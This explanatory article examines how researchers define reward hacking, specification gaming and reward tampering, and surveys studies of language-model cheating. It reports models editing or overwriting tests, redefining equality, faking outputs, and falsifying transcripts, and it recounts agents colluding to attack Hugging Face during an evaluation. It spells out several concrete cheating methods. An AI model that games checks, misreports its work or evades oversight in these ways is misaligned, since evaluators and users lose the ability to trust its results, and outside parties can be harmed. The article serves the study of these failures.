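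Byrnes suggested other names, such as "lying and cheating" or "loophole-finding". He also considered describing the behaviour as generalization from a training process that had rewarded cheating. That description includes the hypothesis that the model would not cheat now if it had never had the chance to cheat successfully in training. Byrnes thought this might or might not be true, and wanted people to state it openly instead of hinting at it with the word "reward".

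Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, who also studies the problem, replied that most tasks have a goal, which is what we want the model to do, and a proxy, which is how we literally evaluate it. In older reinforcement learning, the proxy was the reward. With language models, the proxy depends on the setting; in an evaluation, it is the score. The best-known public list of specification-gaming cases already included an example of this kind. Evaluators had asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After several failures, the model had the script copy the reference model and add random noise to its parameters, so that training seemed to have taken place.

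Nishimura-Gasparian supported this with a thought experiment in which you build a training environment for a friend, with a goal behaviour in mind and a score to measure it. The friend runs a model in it, and the model gets a high score by doing something you did not want. It would be strange if you had to find out whether the friend had used the score to update the model before you could call this specification gaming.

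The two disagree less than it first appears. Nishimura-Gasparian hesitated to use either term when there is no evaluation, because it is then unclear what the proxy is. Nishimura-Gasparian regarded it as a borderline case of specification gaming when a model regularly convinces users that it did what they asked while it secretly did something else. A model that edits tests without fooling the user is not gaming the specification even in that sense. The table applies these views to one act in four settings.

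| Where the model deletes a failing test | What the deletion improves | Specification gaming, in Nishimura-Gasparian's sense? | Training-reward exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, where the remaining tests set the reward | The training reward | Yes | Yes |
| In an evaluation, where the remaining tests set the score | The benchmark score | Yes | Unknown without the training record |
| In a user's project, and the user believes the bug is fixed | The user's opinion of the work | Borderline | Unknown without the training record |
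| In a user's project, and the user notices | Nothing | No | Unknown without the training record |

Byrnes's question settles the last row, where the model had no score to game. It matters less in an evaluation. The thought experiment shows that we can tell whether a model exploited a scoring rule without knowing how the score was used afterwards, because later use cannot change what the model did to get it. But the thought experiment does not show why the model did it. Byrnes's best point is that "reward hacking" suggests rewards taught the model to cheat, which a transcript from an evaluation cannot establish. That point applies to all three rows below the first.

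In his "Don't cheat" example, a model that cheats has disobeyed the specification if that means the prompt, but satisfied it if that means the scoring code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games and found that instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In a test by the evaluation group METR, reprinted in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of cheating at 80 percent.

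By the end of the exchange, Nishimura-Gasparian was inclined to use "specification gaming" for exploits in both training and evaluation, and to keep "reward hacking" mainly for training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) largely follows this usage. It counts an action as gaming if an evaluation function scores it highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. A footnote explains that "reward hacking" sometimes refers only to exploits during reinforcement learning and sometimes to any exploitation of an evaluation function.

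Their eight test settings show that a specification can now consist largely of words. In one, the model acts as a customer-service agent and has to give customers a link for rating its performance. The researchers defined the gaming rate as how much more often the model left out the link with hostile customers than with friendly ones. If it left out the link in 30 percent of hostile conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones, the gaming rate would be 20 percent. In another setting, the model has to complete tasks described in separate files, one of which is empty. The prompt explains that a script will check only loosely for an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The script was named reward.py, but the model received no reward for passing its check.

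Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Telling models not to use the exploit being studied brought the rate close to zero in a sales task but made less difference in programming tasks.

Byrnes's question applies to some of the settings in another form. In the programming tasks, one unit test expects a wrong answer, and a model that passes every test has gamed the specification. But the model's job is to write code that passes the tests, so it might have taken them to be what the user really wanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that they may have missed some ambiguities, but answer that in most settings at least one model rarely games the specification, which suggests that the intended behaviour was recognizable. They also say that without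 access to the frontier models' training, they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

### Cheating at chess

In the best-known demonstration of specification gaming in a language model, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research in 2025 gave several language models tools to act on a computer and asked them to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* recounts that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 sometimes attacked the game environment instead of playing, either by replacing Stockfish with a dummy version or by overwriting the board with a winning position.

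This is clearly task gaming, assuming the researchers wanted a game of chess. Whether it is also training-reward exploitation is unknown. The LessWrong post on terminology points out that the chess paper explains specification gaming with examples from training but demonstrates it without performing or analysing any training. The post doesn't accuse Bondarenko and colleagues of confusing the two, but a reader of the paper could easily think they had found a fault in how OpenAI or DeepSeek rewarded their models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also describe the chess game as a single toy setting, so it shows that these models can cheat when given a hard task, but not how widely they do so.

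A review of the evidence on loss of control over AI raises further doubts. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight worrying properties, including reward hacking. Three of them independently scored each study on three questions, and they settled disagreements by majority vote:

- Does the test measure the property it is meant to measure?
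- Does it cover the whole property?
- Do the results carry over to the real world?

A study could score "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each question. The chess study scored "reasonable" on the first and "proceed with caution" on the other two, which made its evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This label rates the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the property is real. The reviewers criticized the study for questionable prompting, an imprecise definition of the property and too little variation in the prompts. They grouped it with a study in which researchers trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, but warned that the two measured "related but distinct phenomena". In their view, neither shows how readily models would behave this way under natural conditions.

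The "reasonable" score is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' definition of reward hacking, which is a reinforcement learning agent exploiting a misspecified reward. The chess study did not examine a training reward, so it cannot show that one was misspecified. Under the review's rules, a single "insufficient" score would have reduced the study to "speculative". The "reasonable" score is easier to defend if reward hacking means task gaming, because replacing Stockfish is a direct example of cheating on a task. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of task gaming than of reward hacking as the reviewers define it. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its cautious verdict may not apply to newer ones.

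### Definitions in current use

Recent documents still disagree about whether the term requires a training reward.

| Source | Term | Meaning | Does it require a training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Reward hacking | A reinforcement learning agent exploits a misspecified reward | Yes, though they apply it to the chess study |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Specification gaming | An unintended action scores highly on an evaluation function | No |
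| Rogero | Reward hacking | An unexpected and undesirable strategy scores highly on a measure | No |
| Dharna and colleagues | Reward hacking, or specification gaming | An agent finds an effective but unintended way to get reward | Not specified |

Academic work on reinforcement learning tends to use "reward hacking" in the training sense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines it as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Its examples include a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low, and a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for this general kind of failure.

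Evaluators are more likely to use the term for cheating on the tasks they set. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to models that exploit bugs in scoring code or subvert the set-up of a task, although METR notes that its scores are not rewards to the model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* reports such behaviour in models that were not trained on its tasks, yet attributes the behaviour to "optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". The tests did not optimize the models against the proxy, so this explanation needs separate evidence about the models' earlier training.

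NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to using separate words for exploits in training and in evaluations. In a page updated in December 2025, it introduces reward hacking as a training problem and mostly calls exploits in evaluations "cheating", though it also mentions developers' efforts to reduce reward hacking in released models. NIST's test for cheating is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, because then the score no longer measures what it should. The model need not have broken an explicit rule or been in a position to know better. For example, agents on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix bugs in real code bases, looked through the version history and found information about later states of the code. Even if nobody had forbidden this, the score would partly measure looking things up. NIST's test is a good standard for judging a benchmark,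 but it doesn't show whether a model is willing to defy its user.

Rogero's definition covers the goblins, cheating on tests and false claims of success in users' chats. It also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. In one of his examples, a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognize scans from hospitals with higher rates of the disease, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero calls this reward hacking because one measure stood in for another. If the labels were correct, though, Shah and colleagues would call it goal misgeneralization, as they did with the classifier that looked for snow instead of wolves. When "reward hacking" is used this broadly, the reader can no longer tell from the term whether the feedback was wrong. The LessWrong post rejects this extension because one could assign an implicit reward to any training process and then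 count every unwanted behaviour as an exploit of it.

The term is also hard to apply when a model sees a number called a reward but nobody uses it to update the model. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) let models attempt a task, showed them their reward, asked them to reflect if it was too low, and had them try again in the same conversation. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to show that it had completed research it had not done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 percent of the conversations with feedback. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 percent.

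McKee-Reid and colleagues call this procedure "in-context reinforcement learning". The score shaped each new attempt, but the models' parameters stayed fixed, so the result is task gaming by the distinction above. A deployed coding agent does something similar when it reads its test results and tries again. The experiment shows that a visible score can lead a model to cheat without any new training, but not what earlier training contributed.

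McKee-Reid and colleagues also describe reward tampering as "an advanced form of specification gaming", which follows DeepMind's broad use of "gaming" rather than Leike and colleagues' narrower one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting imperfections in the reward function, but every hack in its test environment consists of tampering with a file, so comparing the file before and after reveals the hack.

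## Is an agent that edits its tests or grader tampering with its reward?

When a coding model cheats, it often changes something that was supposed to check its work. This can look like reward tampering even when the thing it changed had no part in producing a reward. Suppose a user asks a model to speed up a program without changing its output. A grader runs tests, times the program and stores a score. The model could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs, editing the tests, overwriting the timer, replacing the grading code or changing the stored score.

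Steven Byrnes suggests drawing the causal chain from the world to the reward and finding the point where the agent intervenes. For this task the chain would be:

submitted program → test results and running time → grading code → stored score → update to the model

The last link in the chain exists only in training. The table lists the five acts roughly in the order of the chain. The final column uses the terms of Everitt and colleagues (2021), who define tampering as breaking a condition the designers relied on in the reward process.

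| Act | Does the edited object set a training reward? | Input to the reward function, or the function itself? | Does the task allow the edit? | Label if the score trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding expected outputs | No, it is the work being scored | Neither, in the sense of a sensor or a rule | The model may edit the program but not fake the solution | Gaming |
| Editing visible tests | Only if the training grader runs the edited copy | Part of the function | Usually not, though some tasks ask for it | Function tampering |
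| Overwriting a timer | Only if the reward depends on its reading | Disputed | No | Input or function tampering |
| Replacing the grading code | Only if that code scores training attempts | The function | No | Function tampering |
| Changing the stored score | Only if the training algorithm reads that copy | The function's output | No | Function tampering |

If nobody uses the score for training, none of the five acts tampers with a training reward, though they may still be task gaming.

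Permission to edit tests matters for task gaming but doesn't settle whether the edit is tampering. A developer who has changed what a function should return may ask a coding assistant to update the tests, which makes editing them part of the task. If the same tests also set a training reward, the edit changes the reward function even though the user asked for it. Whether that is tampering depends on whether the designers had counted on the tests staying the same. Conversely, if a model edits tests it was told to leave alone but the grader uses its own copy, the model has disobeyed an instruction without affecting its reward.

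### Is a timer an input or part of the function?

The timer row has a real precedent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) lists replacing the time function to trick the scoring program among the cheats that METR reported in 2025.

A similar case came up in a dispute about Alex Turner's claim that trained models do not, in general, pursue reward for its own sake. Turner argues that what people call reward hacking in frontier models is almost always specification gaming, meaning finding unintended solutions such as hard-coded test answers, rather than tampering with the reward mechanism. One reader objected with the example of an AI that was told to minimize a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. The reader thought this looked more like tampering, although one could also say that the AI had gamed the instruction to produce a low number,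 and suspected that the distinction was not very natural. Byrnes replied that he would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but agreed that there are probably edge cases.

Everitt and colleagues mention a difference that helps distinguish the two kinds of tampering. A reward function takes a definite string of bits, so one can query it with any input. The link between the world and that input is harder to query because it starts from a state of the world. Suppose the grader gives 1 to a program that finishes in under 10 seconds and 0 otherwise, and the submitted program takes 40 seconds. If a separate timer sends the grader a number, anyone can enter 40 or 0 and see the score. The timer is therefore on the input side, as Byrnes proposes, and overwriting it is input tampering.

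But a grading script often reads the clock itself, before and after running the program, and subtracts. The function's input is then the submitted program, and the function uses the clock to score it. Replacing the clock changes the score the function returns for the same program, which is function tampering. So the reader was right that the line can move, but where it falls depends on the grader's design, which an investigator can look up.

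The reward channel failed regardless of how the dispute is resolved. The recorded reward is 1, but the intended reward is 0, and an untouched grader with a working clock would also give 0. Rescoring the saved reading would repeat the error, as it would with a robot that covers its camera, so an investigator has to rerun the program with a clock that the program cannot alter.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 produced a case that is harder to classify. A test required one value to equal two different strings, which is impossible for an ordinary value. GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object defined as equal to any string. Python lets objects supply their own rule for equality, so the test's comparison ran a rule that GPT-5 had written. The test file and the grading code were unchanged. On Byrnes's chain, the edit was to the submitted program, as in hard-coding, but it took effect inside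 the check. This would fit Everitt and colleagues' criterion for tampering if the designers of a training environment had relied on "equal" having its usual meaning. Comparing the grader's files before and after would not reveal it.

### When models can rewrite their reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether milder cheating could lead to reward tampering. They trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Early on, models could earn reward by telling users what they wanted to hear, and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final task let the model edit the file that computed its reward. Some models did so, although they had never been trained on that task.

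Tampering was rare. Turner counts 8 cases in about 33,000 trials, or roughly 1 in 4,000, and takes this as support for his view that models aren't motivated to tamper with their reward. The count may depend heavily on whether it includes every edit to the reward or only those a model also tried to hide. Zhong and colleagues note that the trained models sometimes changed both the reward function and the training code, which helped them avoid detection. Uuk and colleagues put the rate below one percent, which is the safer figure to quote.

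According to Uuk and colleagues, the behaviour survived both retraining on examples that did not game the tasks and training for harmlessness. They nevertheless advised caution about the study on all three of their validity questions. The experiment does show that a model can carry cheating over from a checklist to the reward function. The low rate is weaker evidence of how often a model would tamper if tampering earned reward, because it never did in the final task.

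Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examined that second situation by training small language models on programming problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to do so. A model could therefore submit a program that compiled but was wrong, replace the tests with harmless print statements, and get 3.5 instead of 0.5. This is function tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and training on the false rewards reinforced it.

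The two main models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same three phases in each of five repetitions. In roughly the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the test function but gained little, because their new tests contained real checks that their own programs failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail.

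The early rewrites show why we can't reliably infer a model's motive from tampering. They count as tampering because they replaced part of the reward process, but a model optimizing only for a high score would have been unlikely to write tests it could fail. It may just have been writing tests along with the code, as programmers ordinarily do.

Wu and Tang then gave the trained models access to the test function on new problems and measured how often they exploited it. They also tested copies of the first two models that had been trained without this access.

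| Model | Hacking rate after training with access | Hacking rate after training without access |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | Not reported |

Both columns come from tests in which the models could rewrite the evaluator, so the difference reflects their training. Training with this access also made the models worse at programming. When the tests could no longer be altered, the copy of Phi-4-mini trained with access solved 1.2 percent of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2 percent for the copy trained without it.

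The models seem to have returned to tampering because they earned little reward from legitimate solutions. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to rewriting tests. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update made both models return to tampering sooner.

Wu and Tang's results are a counterexample to a stronger form of Turner's complaint. Byrnes reads Turner as saying that the cases people call reward hacking always involve interventions near the start of the causal chain, but that people discuss them as though the AI had aimed at the reward signal at the end. Wu and Tang's models intervened late in the chain, on a function that set their training reward. However, the researchers deliberately made this possible to imitate a mistake in file permissions, and they do not claim that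 production systems are usually set up this way. Intervening late in the chain also does not establish that a model wanted the reward.

### When passing means disobeying

ImpossibleBench doesn't use a score to train the model, but its instructions are unusually clear. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written description. In one task, the model has to write a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. For one set of inputs the right answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The "one-off" version of the benchmark makes a single expected answer wrong in this way, while the "conflicting" version includes tests that require two incompatible answers.

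The researchers told the agents to follow the description when it conflicted with the tests. Any agent that passed had violated the specification, so the researchers used the pass rate as the cheating rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also discarded altered tests that the original solution or an unchanged code base could pass. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tests this way because LiveCodeBench lacked standard solutions.

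With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 percent and o3 on 49 percent. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve much less code. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

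Models with similar cheating rates used different methods. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 classify the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. It classified more than 79 percent of those by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder as editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14 percent of their cheats: editing tests, recognizing specific tests and returning the expected answer, redefining equality, and keeping a hidden record so that the same input could give different outputs. If the models had been trained on these scores, most of the Claude cheats would have been function tampering and many of GPT-5's would have been gaming, but the cheating rate counts both.

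Access to the tests affected which methods worked:

| Access to the tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | 49 to 54 percent for the three models above | Full performance |
| Read only | Edits no longer work, but special cases and redefined equality still do | Performance largely restored compared with hidden tests |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Performance falls on the original benchmark |

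In the read-only condition, the researchers restored any edited tests before scoring. This helped most with models that relied on editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Even with hidden tests, a few attempts passed, mostly because the agent had written a solution broad enough to handle unexpected tests. Those agents probably did not cheat in any ordinary sense, since they could not see the tests.

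The wording of the task also affected how often agents cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, without giving the agents tools, so they could not edit the tests. The loosest prompt told agents to implement the description and "pass all tests". They could not do both, so an agent that passed had arguably obeyed half of its instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time under a second prompt that left out the demand to pass. Under the strictest prompt, which told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. In a separate experiment on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. These figures suggest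 that agents sometimes cheated because they had no acceptable way to give up.

Agents here cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy, perhaps because even a shortcut through a complicated code base requires understanding it. In Wu and Tang's training runs, by contrast, harder problems encouraged tampering because honest attempts rarely earned reward. The results are compatible because Wu and Tang's concerns what a model learns to do over many updates, while the result here concerns what a trained model manages to do in a single attempt.

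Zhong and colleagues describe their setting as a form of "in-context reward hacking", in which a model treats passing the tests as the way to maximize its reward. The pass rates alone support only the narrower label "task gaming".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt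 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared infrastructure and credentials.

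This evidence about motive is less certain because the investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates was itself responsible for about 5 percent of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

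If their judgement is right, the attack on Hugging Face belongs in none of the table's five rows, because learning how a scorer works does not change the scorer, its inputs or its output. The attack was preparation for cheating, and agents joined in despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. Other acts in the wider effort do resemble rows of the table. Agents looked for ways to interfere with the scoring process, which would be like replacing the grading code, and for ways to falsify their own transcripts, which they expected the scorer to read.

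That expectation was apparently wrong. The agents had already found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified output, all of it in small, easily noticed trials. The investigators' understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check. If so, the transcripts were not an input to the score, and falsifying them could not have changed it. Byrnes's chain is useful here because he would also mark where an AI's planning is aimed. The agents aimed at the scorer's verdict but edited a record that apparently did not feed into it.

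The evidence therefore supports calling the episode task gaming, with attempts to tamper with an evaluation's scorer. That label describes what the agents did to the evaluation but not the harm to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Calling the episode "reward tampering" in Everitt and colleagues' sense would require evidence that ExploitGym's scores were used as a training reward, and the investigators describe the runs as evaluations. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover those training runs.

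## Why do models cheat at deployment, where no reward is given?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to influence a scorer's verdict, although nobody has shown that the verdict would have been used to train them. Their behaviour is less puzzling if reward is a multiplier in a training update rather than something a model works to collect, because whatever the update strengthened stays in the model's parameters after training. But a model might also have learned to cheat without ever being rewarded for it, or it might be trying to satisfy a grader that it believes is there.

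### Cheating for a score that changes nothing

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks such as making a training script run faster. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, the rate was below 1 percent. METR thought one reason for the difference might be that models can see the scoring code in RE-Bench.

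METR also tested whether different instructions would stop the cheating. Rogero reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that Alzheimer's researchers will use the code, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

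The table gives no sample sizes, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. But cheating remained common under every prompt, including those that explicitly forbade it, so misunderstanding the request is not a good explanation.

METR pointed out that the models got no reward for scoring well on its tests. It took the cheating as evidence that they had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and continued to cheat on similar tasks. That is plausible, but METR tested finished models and did not examine how their developers had trained them.

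A year later, cheating was common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

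METR was trying to estimate Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate depends on how one counts the cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. If cheats count as failures, its success rate is 30 percent and tasks of that length are beyond its horizon. If they count as successes, the rate is 70 percent and the tasks are within its horizon. If METR discards the cheats, the rate is 50 percent, based on only six attempts, and the tasks are exactly at its horizon.

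| How METR treated Sol's cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also warns that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes a model in a particular set-up.

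Sol's exploits could have raised its score, but in *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe two cases where cheating earned nothing. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, TMAX-9B, to work at a computer's command line, then tested it on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. One task was to break a cipher by working out its key from the outside. The agent instead wrote a program that read the key from the cipher's own code. It wrote in its reasoning, "My current solution cheats by accessing feal_key directly. I need to fix this!" It then decided that the task didn't prohibit this and submitted the program anyway.

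In the other case, the agent had to extract figures from a folder of financial documents, but deleted the documents by accident. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the table of results by hand. The agent mentioned in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state of the files.

Both attempts scored 0, so they don't count as specification gaming under definitions that require a high score. The second still shows the agent planning around a check that it could only guess at. Ivison and colleagues found these cases in a light review of their main runs and report no similar review of the model before reinforcement learning. Two examples can't show how often TMAX-9B cheats, or whether the training made it more likely to.

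All of these are evaluations, but similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce searched transcripts of people working with coding agents. It looked for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Both were common, and Transluce rated nearly 2 percent of the transcripts as severe.

### Did training reward the cheating?

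If a coding model was rewarded thousands of times for gaming weak tests, the simplest expectation is that it will game a user's tests too.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how such training affects a model. They taught a model ways to fool coding tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents. Then they used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to use them, and its behaviour also got worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. Rogero lists deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the results. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

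MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but showed much less of the other misconduct. The graders rewarded the same tricks in both versions, so the rewards alone cannot explain the difference. One interpretation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only a technique, without also learning to disobey, as it would if it cheated against instructions. This interpretation is tentative because, according to Rogero, researchers do not understand well why the permission works.

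Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a similar design on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their grader ran submitted programs with pytest, a common testing tool, and had three weaknesses:

- A program could stop the tests early and report success.
- A program could return an object that claimed to be equal to anything.
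- An extra configuration file could make failed tests appear as passes.

A second, stricter grader ran the same test inputs without pytest, which blocked all three tricks. Hu and colleagues used it only to check the results. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the tricks, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one.

All four models learned to hack over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. When the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate on the weak grader rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. When the models had instead learned about the testing tools from documents, they hacked even though the prompt during reinforcement learning never mentioned hacking. One model still identified the tricks as reward hacks when asked about them, but described its own use of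 them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

These experiments show that rewarding cheating can produce a model that cheats. To conclude that this is why a released model such as o3 or Sol cheats, we would also need evidence that its own training rewarded cheating. There is some evidence that cheating is sometimes rewarded in training at frontier laboratories. The OpenAI model that replaced a data library with empty stand-ins did so in a training run where the goal was to pass the tests.

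Weak graders are also easy to create by accident. Ivison and colleagues had another AI model generate 14,601 training tasks, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect them. Sol classified 76.4 percent as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9 percent as leaking the answer. Ivison and colleagues repaired or dropped the faulty tasks before the main training, but did not have the repaired tasks classified again, so we can't rule out that TMAX-9B earned some reward for shortcuts. The 76.4 percent figure comes from one model's classification of one set of tasks, and a weak check doesn't prove that any agent exploited it.

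Rogero argues that something similar preceded the attack on Hugging Face. For over two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system during training. At first they used it to pass messages, and later they had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access and continued training, but within days they had found another way to communicate through the system. Rogero says that training on these successes reinforced the models' tendency to work together to find exploits. That would follow if the exploits helped the models score well, but the models' use of the system is not enough to show that the exploits helped.

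Wu and Tang's study comes closest to a controlled comparison. Small models trained with access to their tests overwrote those tests far more often than copies trained without access. For this particular cheat, most of the difference came from practicing it in training and being rewarded.

### Cheating without rewarded practice

Correct rewards can also leave a model more inclined to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with three steps:

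1. The researchers gave a model a prompt that encouraged it to hack, and collected its answers to coding problems.
2. They removed every answer that contained a hack.
3. They trained the model on the remaining answers, without the encouraging prompt.

The trained model hacked more than before, although every answer it had learned from was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning that came with those answers. The encouraging prompt had led the model to think about the tests and how to exploit them, even when it then solved the problem properly. Training strengthened that reasoning along with the honest solution. A grader that checks only the final program can't detect such reasoning.

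The experiment used a prompt that asked for hacking, which ordinary training usually does not include. It therefore gives stronger evidence that correct outcome labels are not enough to prevent hacking than that this process explains why released models hack.

Other researchers have found that training a model on documents about reward hacking also makes it cheat more, even without practice at cheating. Language models read a great deal about AI systems before reinforcement learning starts, so some inclination to cheat could come from there. But Hu and colleagues found a limit to this in their small models when they tested whether other agents would copy hacks from a model that had learned to hack. The agents copied almost no hacks from a model trained only on the documents, or from one trained only with reinforcement learning. Counting copied hacks is an indirect measure, but the result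 suggests that knowing about the tricks and earning reward for them had to occur together.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples instead of earning a score. The examples showed cheating on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions to satisfy a flawed measure. The trained models went on to cheat in new ways and sometimes behaved badly in unrelated situations. The training demonstrated cheating but didn't reward it, so the result falls between those of the perfect-labels experiment, which taught only honest answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded hacks.

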